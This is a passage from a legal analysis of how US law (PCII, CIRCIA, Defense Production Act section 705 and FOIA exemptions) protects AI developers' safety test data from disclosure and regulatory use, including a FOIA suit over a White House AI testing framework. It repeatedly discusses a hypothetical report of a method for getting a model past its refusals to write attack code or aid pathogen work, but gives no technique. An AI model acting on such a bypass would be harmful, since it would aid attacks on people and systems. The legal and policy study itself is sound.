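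A California appeals court rejected this argument in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009). It held that the federal ban on release applies to governments that receive infrastructure information as PCII, not to those that submit it. Santa Clara had made the map and submitted it to Homeland Security, so California's public-records law still governed the county's own copy. Otherwise, a local government could keep any record it wanted secret by submitting it to the department.

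The distinction would matter to a developer that dealt with states directly. If CISA passed the developer's safeguard report to California as PCII, the state could not release it. But if the developer sent the same report straight to a California regulator, the state would not have received it as PCII, and by the court's reasoning state law would decide whether the public could see it. A public university that reported a safeguard failure it had found to CISA would be in the county's position, and its original notes would be open to a request under state records law.

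CIRCIA's wording is broader. It exempts reports made under it from "any provision" of state, tribal or local law requiring disclosure, including open-meetings laws, regardless of who gave the report to whom. A city that reported a cyberattack to CISA could therefore argue that its own copy of the report is exempt. The underlying records, such as emails about the attack, are not reports and would probably stay subject to state law.

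Section 705 does not mention the states. If Commerce gave a developer's compelled information to a state agency and the state's law required its release, the developer would have to argue that the federal ban on disclosure overrides that law. The argument is reasonable, since federal law prevails over conflicting state law, but to accept it a judge would have to infer what Congress stated explicitly in the other two statutes.

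### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

In 2026 the government invoked Exemption 3 to withhold records about AI testing. The case, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, concerns the White House's unpublished testing framework.

The plaintiff, Protect Democracy, is a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. On August 7 it sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, and to the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered six categories of record. It asked for the framework's full text, the companies taking part and its legal authority, and for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the software vulnerability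 clearinghouse that grew out of the June executive order.

Protect Democracy wanted what it called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". It did not ask for any model's test results, and its *Complaint* (2026) disclaimed any interest in the classified benchmarks that determine which models the framework covers. An unnamed White House official had given it some reason to think the framework was unclassified by telling Axios in early August that the administration was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified.

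ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal to hurry, appealed, and sued in Washington on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the judge to order searches by September 15 and production by September 30. Protect Democracy argued that each new model would otherwise pass through the framework before outsiders could examine the rules, and that winning later could not restore the lost time.

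The science office produced 132 pages within two weeks. Gary Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had redacted nearly all of them. The pages showed very little except that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the two sides then agreed in a joint filing on September 15 to narrow the request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE that officials had given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records of legal authority for both programs.

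ONCD answered for all four defendants on October 30. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, maintaining that no part could be separated and released. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

Protect Democracy posted the letter along with its Vaughn index, the list in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its reasons. As Bot Mutiny describe it, the index has three kinds of entry:

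| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

The draft order is the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It predates both programs, and officials said it includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law. The index does not list any record as containing GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

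Exemption 1 covers classified information, and ONCD wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That statement is in tension with the official's remark in August. The remark does not necessarily rule out the exemption, because the 2009 order on classification lets agencies classify a record after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part in reviewing each document. The government would have to show that it followed those steps.

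Exemption 5 covers internal advice and other privileged communications. It usually protects drafts and recommendations but not the policy an agency finally adopts, so it is more likely to cover the draft order than the finished framework. The government also claimed the privilege for presidential communications, which can extend to final documents. But in 2013 a Washington judge refused to apply that privilege to a presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely within the government. Protect Democracy says the finished framework also went to AI companies.

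### Does the 2015 Information Sharing Act fit?

The government based its Exemption 3 claim on the 2015 Information Sharing Act, a temporary law that encourages companies to share information about cyber threats with each other and with federal agencies. The act qualifies as an Exemption 3 statute because 6 U.S.C. 1504(d)(3) requires agencies to withhold protected information "without discretion" and cites Exemption 3 (section 552(b)(3)). It is less clear whether the act covers the 29 records.

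The provision protects only a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" shared with the federal government under the act. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a security vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, or the harm an attack has caused. A defensive measure is an action, device, procedure or technique applied to an information system to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability.

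The framework is a poor match. Federal officials wrote it, so no company shared it with the government, although developers may have contributed to drafts. Judging by the executive order, it should set out how a model comes to be covered, how long the government gets access, and how developers and officials choose trusted partners. None of this identifies a particular vulnerability or attack. The government's best argument is that early testing is a "procedure" for preventing cyberattacks, and that the framework describes it. But a defensive measure is applied to an information system, while the framework sets terms between companies and agencies. The argument would also make almost any federal cybersecurity policy secret.

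The messages about trusted partners are a closer case, because some of the information in them came from companies. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted to ONCD "for national security purposes". That answers the objection that nobody shared anything, but a customer's name is still not a threat indicator. Although a list of banks and power companies with early access to a model would interest an attacker, it describes no threat to those companies and no flaw in their systems. The government might call early access a defensive measure, since the partners can use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses. Even then, the measure would be what the partners do with the model, not their names.

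The act fits GOLD EAGLE much better, because companies send the clearinghouse the kind of vulnerability reports that Congress had in mind. Protect Democracy noted that when the program launched, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal of the act. But the testing framework comes from a different section of the executive order, and the government has applied the clearinghouse's confidentiality law to the framework's records.

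No court appears to have ruled on these claims. A judge may never need to decide what the 2015 act covers, because an agency needs only one valid exemption for each piece of information. Exemption 4 fits the customer names better, and Exemption 1 would be enough for the messages if the government properly classified them.

But accepting the classification would not settle the Exemption 3 claim. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarizes a 2025 case in which a Washington judge could consider Exemptions 1 and 3 more or less together, because both depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. In the AI case, the exemptions protect different things. Disclosing a customer's name might endanger national security even if the name is not a cyber threat indicator.

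The same definitions would cover some AI test data that companies share under the act. If a developer's model found a flaw in a widely used web browser, the developer's report of the flaw would be a threat indicator. So would a report that the developer's own servers were vulnerable to theft.

It is less certain that the act covers the safeguard report. The report describes a way around a control, and the act covers any "method of defeating a security control", but it defines a security control as one that protects an information system or the information on it from unauthorized interference. A model's refusal to write attack code may not fit that definition, because it protects other people's systems from the model's user, and bypassing it leaves the developer's own system working normally. The developer could reply that the method leads directly to working attacks, which are clearly cyber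 threats. That argument would not work for a method of getting help with a pathogen, because the danger there has nothing to do with computers.

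## Voluntary, required and compelled submissions

Protection under the three model regimes depends partly on how the government obtained a document. PCII covers information that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CIRCIA mostly covers reports that companies must make, and section 705 covers information that the President demands. A safeguard report obtained in any other way gets none of these protections, even if its contents are dangerous.

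### How information becomes PCII

The information must first be "critical infrastructure information". The program's regulations, in eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, define this as information "not customarily in the public domain" that relates to the security of critical infrastructure or of a protected system. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets so vital to the country that losing them would debilitate its security, economy, or public health or safety. A protected system is any service, process or computer system, including a single computer program, that directly or indirectly affects whether an infrastructure facility can keep working.

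The definition's examples include information about actual, possible or threatened attacks on infrastructure. They also include information about how well infrastructure can resist attack, such as security tests and vulnerability assessments, and about related repairs and operating problems. A power company's report on how testers broke into its control room clearly qualifies.

Under 6 U.S.C. 673, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2024), the company must then mark a document with an "express statement" that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection under the 2002 act. If it gives the information orally, it must follow up in writing within a reasonable time. CISA also wants a signed statement that identifies the company and certifies that the information is not customarily public. These steps are simple for a formal report but would be easier to forget after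 a video call in which one of the developer's engineers answered a tester's questions.

Sending the information to the right place matters more. The statute protects only what companies submit to a "covered Federal agency", which it defines as DHS alone. CISA's rules require the submission to reach the PCII program office or an official designated by the program's manager, and that official may work at another agency. If the developer puts the express statement on its safeguard report and sends the report to CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, PCII will not cover it unless the manager has designated someone there to receive it.

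Protection begins when the program office or a designated official receives the information, before anyone has decided whether it qualifies. The office has 30 days to acknowledge the submission and issue a tracking number. If the paperwork is defective, the office has 30 days to notify the company, which then has another 30 days to correct it. The office can also add a missing label itself. The manager then reviews the contents "as soon as practicable", with no firm deadline. Information that passes this review, called validation, is marked as PCII, with a warning about penalties for unauthorized release.

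If the office initially concludes that the information does not qualify, the company has 30 days to argue that it does, and it can withdraw the submission at any time before the final decision. It can also choose whether, after a rejection, CISA returns the information, destroys it, or keeps it without PCII protection. If the company does not reply, CISA returns the information, or destroys it if returning it is impractical.

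A developer therefore risks little public exposure by submitting a report, even if it is rejected, because FOIA does not cover a document that the agency no longer has. But officials who read the rejected report will still know about the safeguard failure.

Unlike Exemption 4, validation lets the developer learn early whether its information is protected. CISA can speed this up by declaring a type of information protected in advance. Documents of that type then count as validated when CISA receives them, as long as they carry the express statement. CISA could create such a category for AI security findings, but only for findings that already meet the definition of critical infrastructure information.

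### What "voluntary" means

Under the PCII statute, 6 U.S.C. 671, a submission is voluntary if DHS did not exercise "legal authority to compel" it, even if the White House or a large customer pressured the company to submit. On a literal reading, a company could volunteer information to DHS even if the Commerce Department had ordered it to provide the same information.

Two other provisions limit what a company could gain by giving information to DHS. Doing so does not satisfy a duty to give the information to another agency, and the statute does not restrict information that an agency, or anyone else, lawfully obtains another way. If a developer had to report to Commerce and also sent CISA a copy, PCII protection might cover CISA's copy but would not cover the one at Commerce.

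The definition excludes certain filings and sales documents in securities lawsuits. A more important exclusion for AI covers information that a company submits during a regulatory proceeding, or that is used as a basis for license or permit decisions. Without this exclusion, a company could get a permit using documents that the public could never examine.

CISA reads the exclusion narrowly. Under its regulations, the exclusion covers only information that a company previously submitted to DHS, and only if the submission was for a license, permit or regulatory proceeding in which DHS makes the decision. The U.S. Code does not state either limit. A court might reject CISA's reading because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

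### CIRCIA's reporting duties

Under CIRCIA, reports are protected even when companies are required to submit them. Once CISA's rule takes effect, covered companies must report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The government previously relied on companies to cooperate. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the change to concerns after the SolarWinds hack, which reached many federal agencies through a software supplier, and the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline.

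Congress left CISA to decide which companies must report. CISA's 2024 proposal covers companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors if they are too big to count as small businesses or meet criteria specific to their sector (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). Information technology is one of the sectors, so the largest AI developers would probably have to report.

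Under the proposal, an incident is reportable if it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, seriously affects safety, significantly disrupts operations, or comes through a significant compromise of another company. The affected systems do not have to be critical infrastructure themselves. If thieves copied a developer's model weights, the developer would probably have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality. A test showing that a user could bypass the model's refusals through conversation would not be an incident.

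6 U.S.C. 681c gives the same protections to incident reports that companies submit voluntarily and to extra details that they add to required reports. A developer reporting a break-in could therefore add what it knew about the weakness that let the thieves in.

CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline set by Congress. It then aimed for May 2026, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. CISA planned town hall meetings for March and April, but a DHS shutdown delayed them until June. In July the administration set September as its new target.

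CISA missed that deadline too. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the final CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10. Such reviews can take up to 90 days. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, another Wiley piece, noted in October that the draft was not public and that nobody outside the government knew how far CISA had changed its proposal. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. CISA encourages everyone else to report voluntarily, and PCII protection is available for what they send.

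At the June meetings, some companies warned that detailed reports would collect their system designs, security controls and unrepaired weaknesses in one place, a worry AI developers share. CISA acknowledged the problem and seemed willing to consider asking for less. Many companies also wanted fewer overlapping duties. CIRCIA lets a company skip its report to CISA if it must send a substantially similar one to another agency on a similar timetable, and that agency has agreed to share it. The 2024 proposal identified no existing requirement that would qualify. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

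### Section 705 and industrial-base surveys

Section 705 protects only information the government obtains under that section, so its scope depends on the President's power to request information. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President obtain information from anyone "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" if it is necessary or appropriate for administering the Defense Production Act. The President can also demand reports, inspect property and take sworn testimony. A court can order a company to obey a subpoena, and anyone who willfully refuses a valid demand risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

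Before the government uses the power, Congress requires a competent official to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. The government must also make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

Since 2003 the section has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, conducts these studies through mandatory surveys. The armed services, DHS, NASA and other agencies request the studies, and the surveys cover topics such as companies' suppliers, finances, employees and research. BIS's *15 CFR Part 702*, a page for companies that receive a survey, says their individual answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding.

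Under the survey regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Confidential information*, BIS deems everything that companies submit in response to a survey confidential, so they do not need to label their answers. Someone who supplies information under section 705 outside a survey can get the same treatment by asking for it.

### The AI survey of 2024

President Biden applied this power to AI in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety.

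Until Commerce set its own threshold, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* calculated that 10^26 operations was about 318 times the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It also cited a *Time* report that officials had set the threshold to exclude existing models but cover the next generation.

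The order required developers to report their training plans, who possessed the weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and how their models performed in red-team tests. These tests included checks of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to develop, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The order covered most of what developers now volunteer to CAISI, except access to the models.

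On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan at a Hoover Institution event, and the law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) summarized her remarks the same day. Because this was an industrial-base survey, section 705 protected the answers automatically.

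### The proposed reporting rule

In September 2024, BIS proposed making the survey a permanent requirement. Under the proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), a developer would notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have to do the same. BIS would then send questions on the topics in the executive order, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

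In the proposal, BIS promised to treat all the information as confidential, with "all the protections of section 705(d)". It called the data "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store them. But it had not settled on a system for handling the companies' answers, and companies were to email their quarterly notifications, which would reveal training runs planned for the next six months.

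In ITPro's *The US government wants big tech to prove how secure its AI*, a manager at a software company warned that the rule's paperwork could burden smaller firms and slow innovation. But in Chaudhry (2024), *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports and create a confidential channel for employees of AI companies.

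### The objection that Biden stretched the act

Lawyers had doubted the order's legal basis from the start. Morrison Foerster asked in its 2023 alert whether the Defense Production Act allowed these demands. Ashley Mehra (2025) argued that it did not, in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. According to Mehra, Congress wrote the act to secure goods needed for national defense. President Truman used it to supply the Korean War, and President Trump used it to get ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mehra saw no connection between collecting reports about what an AI model might do and producing, stockpiling or prioritizing tangible goods.

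The history is a stronger argument against other uses of the Defense Production Act than against this one. Section 705 concerns information, and Congress authorized industry studies under it. The act's definition of national defense also includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A survey of who was building powerful models, and whether military suppliers could rely on them, was close to an ordinary industrial-base study.

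The permanent rule was harder to defend. BIS argued that it needed red-team results because enemies might use AI to develop weapons and the defense industry had to be ready. By that reasoning, the President could require quarterly safety reports from any industry whose products an enemy might misuse. A company could also have pointed to the condition about existing data, since Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to testing by CAISI's predecessor less than two weeks before BIS released its proposal. BIS could have replied that two voluntary agreements did not give the government adequate data on the whole industry.

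The objection also matters for confidentiality. If a court found that section 705 did not authorize a demand, a requester could argue that the government had not obtained the answers "under this section", so the section's ban on disclosure did not apply. The developer would argue that it should keep its protection even if officials had exceeded their powers, and a judge would probably be sympathetic.

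No court appears to have decided any of this, because BIS never completed the rule. The proposal would have added a section 702.7 to the survey regulations, but Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 702* shows that they still end at section 702.6. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the instruction to survey AI developers but did not change section 705. A President could order another survey without going to Congress, as long as the underlying temporary power remained in force.

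### Applying the entry rules to AI testing

The developer could give its safeguard report to CAISI under a voluntary agreement, as a condition of a federal contract, or because a new statute required it. The table shows whether the report would meet each regime's entry rules.

| Why the developer submits | PCII | CIRCIA | Section 705 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Only if it also goes through the PCII program and concerns infrastructure security | No, because it does not describe an incident | Only if Commerce requests it under section 705 |
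| Condition of a federal contract | Probably voluntary, but with the same limits | No, for the same reason | No, because a contract term is not a section 705 demand |
| New testing statute | Not if DHS compels it; otherwise only a copy volunteered through the program | No, unless Congress extends CIRCIA to test data | No, unless the new law uses section 705 |

Officials could solve part of the problem for voluntary testing without Congress. The June 2026 executive order already gives CISA a role in designing the testing framework, so the framework could direct developers to send written findings on infrastructure security through the PCII program. CISA could also designate someone at CAISI to receive them.

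Commerce could instead ask for the report under section 705, even though the developer was willing to supply it. Companies sometimes ask for a "friendly subpoena" so they can hand over records under legal compulsion, and the words "or otherwise" in section 705 may cover a less formal request. But the developer would be inviting a demand backed by criminal penalties, and Commerce might not limit a later demand to what the developer wanted to share. If BIS made the request, the safeguard report would also go to the bureau that administers export controls.

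PCII would be a poor fit for results submitted under a testing statute. If DHS had the power to require the results, submitting them would not be voluntary. If Commerce had that power, its own copy would fall outside the program. And if a developer needed the government's approval to release a model, a court could treat the results as the basis for a licensing decision, and the PCII statute excludes information used that way. Congress would do better to follow CIRCIA and put the duty to submit test data and the protection for that data in the same law.

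### Does a contract condition destroy voluntariness?

The PCII definition of a voluntary submission favors the developer. A company that does not want its model tested can decline to bid, and a condition set by the General Services Administration or CAISI is not an exercise of DHS's authority. CISA's regulations also treat information as voluntarily submitted when a company gives it to DHS while seeking "a federal preference or benefit". Their examples are applications for security grants and applications under the SAFETY Act, which limits the liability of companies that sell antiterrorism technology. A contract is a benefit in much the same sense.

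A requester could argue that information a bidder must provide to compete for a contract is not submitted voluntarily under the PCII statute. The Justice Department took that view of Exemption 4 in 1993, when the exemption still treated volunteered and required information differently. It advised agencies that although bidders chose to seek a contract, they were required to provide any information without which the agency would not consider their bids. But unlike Exemption 4, the PCII statute defines "voluntary", and its definition depends on legal compulsion by DHS.

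The developer's position weakens once it has signed a contract, especially if DHS is the customer. The contract may require the developer to report new safeguard failures for years, and DHS could sue or terminate the contract if the developer refused. A judge might call that a legal power to compel. CISA could reply that the developer agreed to the duty, and that DHS was enforcing the contract as any other buyer could. The rule on federal benefits helps less here because the developer is no longer seeking one.

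Even if the submission were clearly voluntary, PCII protection might not help much. The contract would probably require the developer to give its results to CAISI or the agency buying the model, and PCII protection would not cover those copies because they had not gone through the PCII program. The developer could send CISA another copy, but this would do little good if someone could still request the original from Commerce.

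Contracts may also require companies to report actual break-ins. Rules on sensitive but unclassified government data will require contractors to report breaches within 72 hours, according to Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*. A developer that held such data could have to report the same attack twice, once under its contract and once under CIRCIA, unless CISA accepted the contract report in place of the CIRCIA report.

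### Are safeguard failures about critical infrastructure?

Even if the developer voluntarily sends its report to the right office, PCII protects the report only if it relates to the security of critical infrastructure or a protected system. Some AI test data clearly meet this requirement. For example, if a model finds a flaw in the software that controls water pumps, a report of that flaw is exactly the kind of information Congress meant to protect.

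The safeguard report is less straightforward. It explains how to make a model write working attack code, which an attacker could use against a power grid. The definition includes information about "potential" attacks on infrastructure, and its phrase "related to" is loose and broader than the 2015 Information Sharing Act's wording on security controls. A developer could strengthen its case by showing that the method produced code capable of attacking industrial equipment.

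However, the definition is mainly about infrastructure and its defenses, and the safeguard report describes a weakness in a tool that an attacker might use. If such a weakness qualified, a flaw in almost any general-purpose hacking tool would too. The program's manager could reasonably validate test results that involved infrastructure software and reject a report about attack code in general.

The answer may also depend on who uses the model. Suppose one of the developer's two early customers is a power company that uses the model to help run its network. The model might then be a protected system because it affects whether the network keeps working, and a way around the model's safeguards could be a weakness in that system. A report that did not qualify before the sale to the power company could therefore qualify after it. This argument would fail if the company only used the model to draft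 emails.

A description of how the developer guards its weights may not count as information about critical infrastructure, which means systems whose incapacity or destruction would do grave damage. A thief who copies the weights leaves the developer's computers running normally. The developer would have to show that hospitals, banks or other vital services depended on its systems, or that the same security gap would let an attacker shut them down.

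A way to get a model's help with a pathogen is the hardest to fit within the definition, which requires a connection to infrastructure. A pathogen may be more dangerous than a cyberattack, but its target is people. According to the Congressional Research Service, an early version of the House bill in 2002 would have exempted information about "infrastructure vulnerabilities or other vulnerabilities to terrorism". Under that broader wording, the developer could have argued that a model that would help make a biological weapon was a vulnerability to terrorism. The definition Congress enacted does not include those words.

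## Limits on using the data against the developer

Confidentiality rules don't stop officials from acting on what they read. The export control bureau, BIS, could keep the developer's safeguard report secret and still order the developer to withdraw the model, unless a use restriction prevented it.

The PCII statute and CIRCIA both restrict use of the information, in different words, while section 705 restricts only disclosure. The safeguard report may fall outside all three laws. But Congress could copy the wording of any of them into a law on AI test data, and small differences in that wording would determine how easily the data could be used against the developer.

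### "Collateral regulatory purposes" under PCII

According to the Congressional Research Service, companies had sought several protections, including a limit on using PCII in civil actions. The President proposed a FOIA exemption in 2002, and a House committee added the limit on civil actions.

Under 6 U.S.C. 673, in the U.S. Code (2024), nobody may use qualifying information "directly" in a civil action without the submitter's written consent. This binds federal, state and local authorities as well as private plaintiffs. The company must have submitted the information in good faith, which is easy to show because DHS's 2006 rule, published in the Federal Register (2006), requires only that someone could reasonably consider it critical infrastructure information. Validation by the PCII program conclusively establishes good faith.

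A separate clause limits what federal officials do with the information outside court. Unless the submitter agrees in writing, they may use it only for the infrastructure-security purposes of the PCII statute or to investigate or prosecute a crime. They may also disclose it to Congress and its auditors. State and local officials may use it only to protect infrastructure or pursue a crime.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *FOIA exemptions and restrictions on use of PCII* bars an agency that receives Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) from using it for "any other collateral regulatory purposes" unless both the submitter and the PCII program's manager consent in writing. While the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was drafting the rule, several commenters worried that agencies would use PCII to enforce workplace safety or environmental law. DHS answered that Congress had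 clearly forbidden this.

Some commenters also pointed out that an official who handles worker safety can't forget what a PCII document revealed, and would "inevitably" use it. DHS partly addressed this concern by promising to consider it when choosing who should receive a document, and by inviting companies to discuss restrictions before submitting one. A developer could ask, for instance, that nobody at BIS read the safeguard report.

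The word "collateral" suggests regulation that has little to do with infrastructure security, so an agency that regulates that security could argue that enforcing its own rules is a permitted purpose. BIS could make a similar argument about a model that writes code for attacking power grids, because withdrawing the model would protect the grid. The limit on lawsuits would not help the developer, since an export control order is not a civil action.

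The developer would also have trouble enforcing the restriction. The PCII statute gives companies no right to sue over violations, and its criminal penalty covers officials who disclose information but not those who misuse it without disclosing it. The developer could still ask a court under the Administrative Procedure Act to set aside an order based on PCII, but it would have no obvious remedy if an official used the report only to decide which company to investigate.

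### "Solely" under CIRCIA

CIRCIA addresses regulators more directly. Under 6 U.S.C. 681e, federal, state, local and tribal governments may not use information about a cyber incident to regulate the company that reported it, "including through an enforcement action", if they obtained the information "solely" through a report to CISA.

The ban in the 2015 Information Sharing Act is similar to CIRCIA's, but it protects a company's "lawful activities" and the steps it takes to meet mandatory standards. CIRCIA omits the word "lawful", so a regulator could not avoid its ban by showing that the company had broken a rule.

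Another exception in CIRCIA lets a regulator use the reports if it expressly allows companies to meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. CISA's 2024 proposal cites the Transportation Security Administration, which already tells the companies it regulates to send their incident reports to CISA. Such a company files one report instead of two, but gives up its protection against that regulator. A developer would face the same tradeoff if a state with its own AI reporting law agreed to accept a federal report.

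Agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity may also use the reports to write or carry out general rules. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies* distinguishes these sector-wide rules from action against one company. Several reports of stolen model weights could thus lead to new security requirements for every developer, including those that reported the thefts.

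Companies that hide an incident can lose their protection. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, the agency can ask the company for information, and a company that answers gets the same protection as if it had reported. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena. Under 6 U.S.C. 681d, the director may then give the subpoenaed information to the Attorney General or a regulator, who may use it for prosecution or enforcement.

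CISA's proposed rule goes further and would deny subpoenaed information all of CIRCIA's protections, including the FOIA exemption. It would also deny those protections to reports containing deliberate and important falsehoods. CISA may change its approach in the final rule, but it cannot change the statute.

CIRCIA also lists the purposes for which federal agencies may use a report at all:

- protecting information systems
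- identifying cyber threats and security vulnerabilities
- preventing a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- dealing with serious threats to children
- preventing or prosecuting crimes that arise from the incident, along with certain others such as identity theft and espionage

General consumer protection is not on the list.

The ban on regulatory use protects the company that reports, not others the report mentions. If a power company told CISA that an attacker had broken in with the help of the developer's model, the ban would protect the power company but not the developer. Federal agencies could still use the report only for the permitted purposes, but CIRCIA does not impose that limit on the states.

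### No use restriction in section 705

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, lets the President collect information for "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. Nothing in the section stops BIS's export control staff from acting on what its survey staff have collected. BIS's assurance to companies about their survey answers covers government funding but not export controls.

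The section once contained stronger limits. One clause, which Congress removed in 1970, gave immunity from prosecution to people whom the government forced to testify after they claimed the right against self-incrimination. In 1953, Congress added another clause that kept certain records of the Korean War price control agency from other federal agencies, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress repealed that clause in 1992.

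### Derivative use

Derivative use means using protected information to find other evidence and then acting on that evidence. Criminal law has a strict rule against it, and none of the three regimes has a comparable one. When Congress removed the immunity clause from section 705, it also passed a general immunity statute that bars prosecutors from using a witness's compelled testimony, or anything derived from it, against that witness. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source.

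Suppose someone at CAISI mentions the safeguard failure to a regulator. The regulator never sees the report, but it now knows what to look for. It subpoenas the developer's test logs and internal emails, which contain the same facts, and fines the developer based on the logs.

The developer would have a good argument against the conversation itself, because officials may not disclose PCII for unrelated regulation. The argument against the subpoena is less clear. Congress barred only "direct" use of PCII in civil actions, but it omitted "direct" when it limited the purposes for which officials may use PCII. The developer could therefore argue that this second limit also covers indirect uses, such as deciding which documents to demand.

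The regulator would respond that the PCII statute preserves every agency's ability to obtain the same information in some other way and to use it as the law allows. The statute does not settle whether a subpoena prompted by a PCII document counts as another way. In 2006 DHS wrote only that facts that exist independently and that a litigant obtains from other sources "can present a different question".

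CIRCIA's wording favors the regulator, because the ban covers only facts obtained "solely" through a report, and the regulator also has them from the logs the developer handed over. CISA similarly takes the view that the ban doesn't cover a separate report of the same incident that a company makes to another agency under that agency's own rules. A commentary in Federal News Network calls this kind of gap a "critical weakness" because officials could use a report as a "roadmap" for getting the same data from the company.

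The developer has a better argument under CIRCIA, which limits the use of a report to listed purposes. A federal consumer protection agency that used a report to plan an investigation would have a purpose that is not on the list. A cybersecurity regulator could more plausibly claim that its investigation protected information systems, which is a listed purpose.

The table applies each regime's wording to the example.

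| Step | PCII wording | CIRCIA wording | Section 705 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI tells the regulator about the failure | Barred if the regulation is unrelated to infrastructure security | Allowed only for a listed purpose | Barred only if telling another agency counts as disclosure |
| The regulator fines the developer using the report alone | Barred, with the same condition | Barred, unless the regulator accepts such reports in place of its own | Allowed |
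| The regulator uses what it heard to draft a subpoena | Arguably barred | Allowed only for a listed purpose | Allowed |
| The regulator fines the developer using the subpoenaed logs | Unclear | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The developer might never learn about the conversation. The subpoena probably would not mention CAISI, and neither PCII nor CIRCIA requires a regulator to prove where it got the idea. An outside researcher might also have found the same way around the safeguards and published it. The regulator would then have an independent source, and even the rule from *Kastigar* would not stop the regulator.

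### Discovery and evidence

A company hacked with code from the developer's model might sue the developer and demand the safeguard report in discovery. Section 705's ban on disclosure might keep the government from handing over its copy, but this would be little help because the plaintiff could demand the developer's own copy.

CIRCIA has a much clearer rule. Nobody may obtain a report through discovery, put it in evidence, or otherwise use it in a proceeding before any court or regulatory body, federal or state. The rule also covers drafts, emails and other records that the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report.

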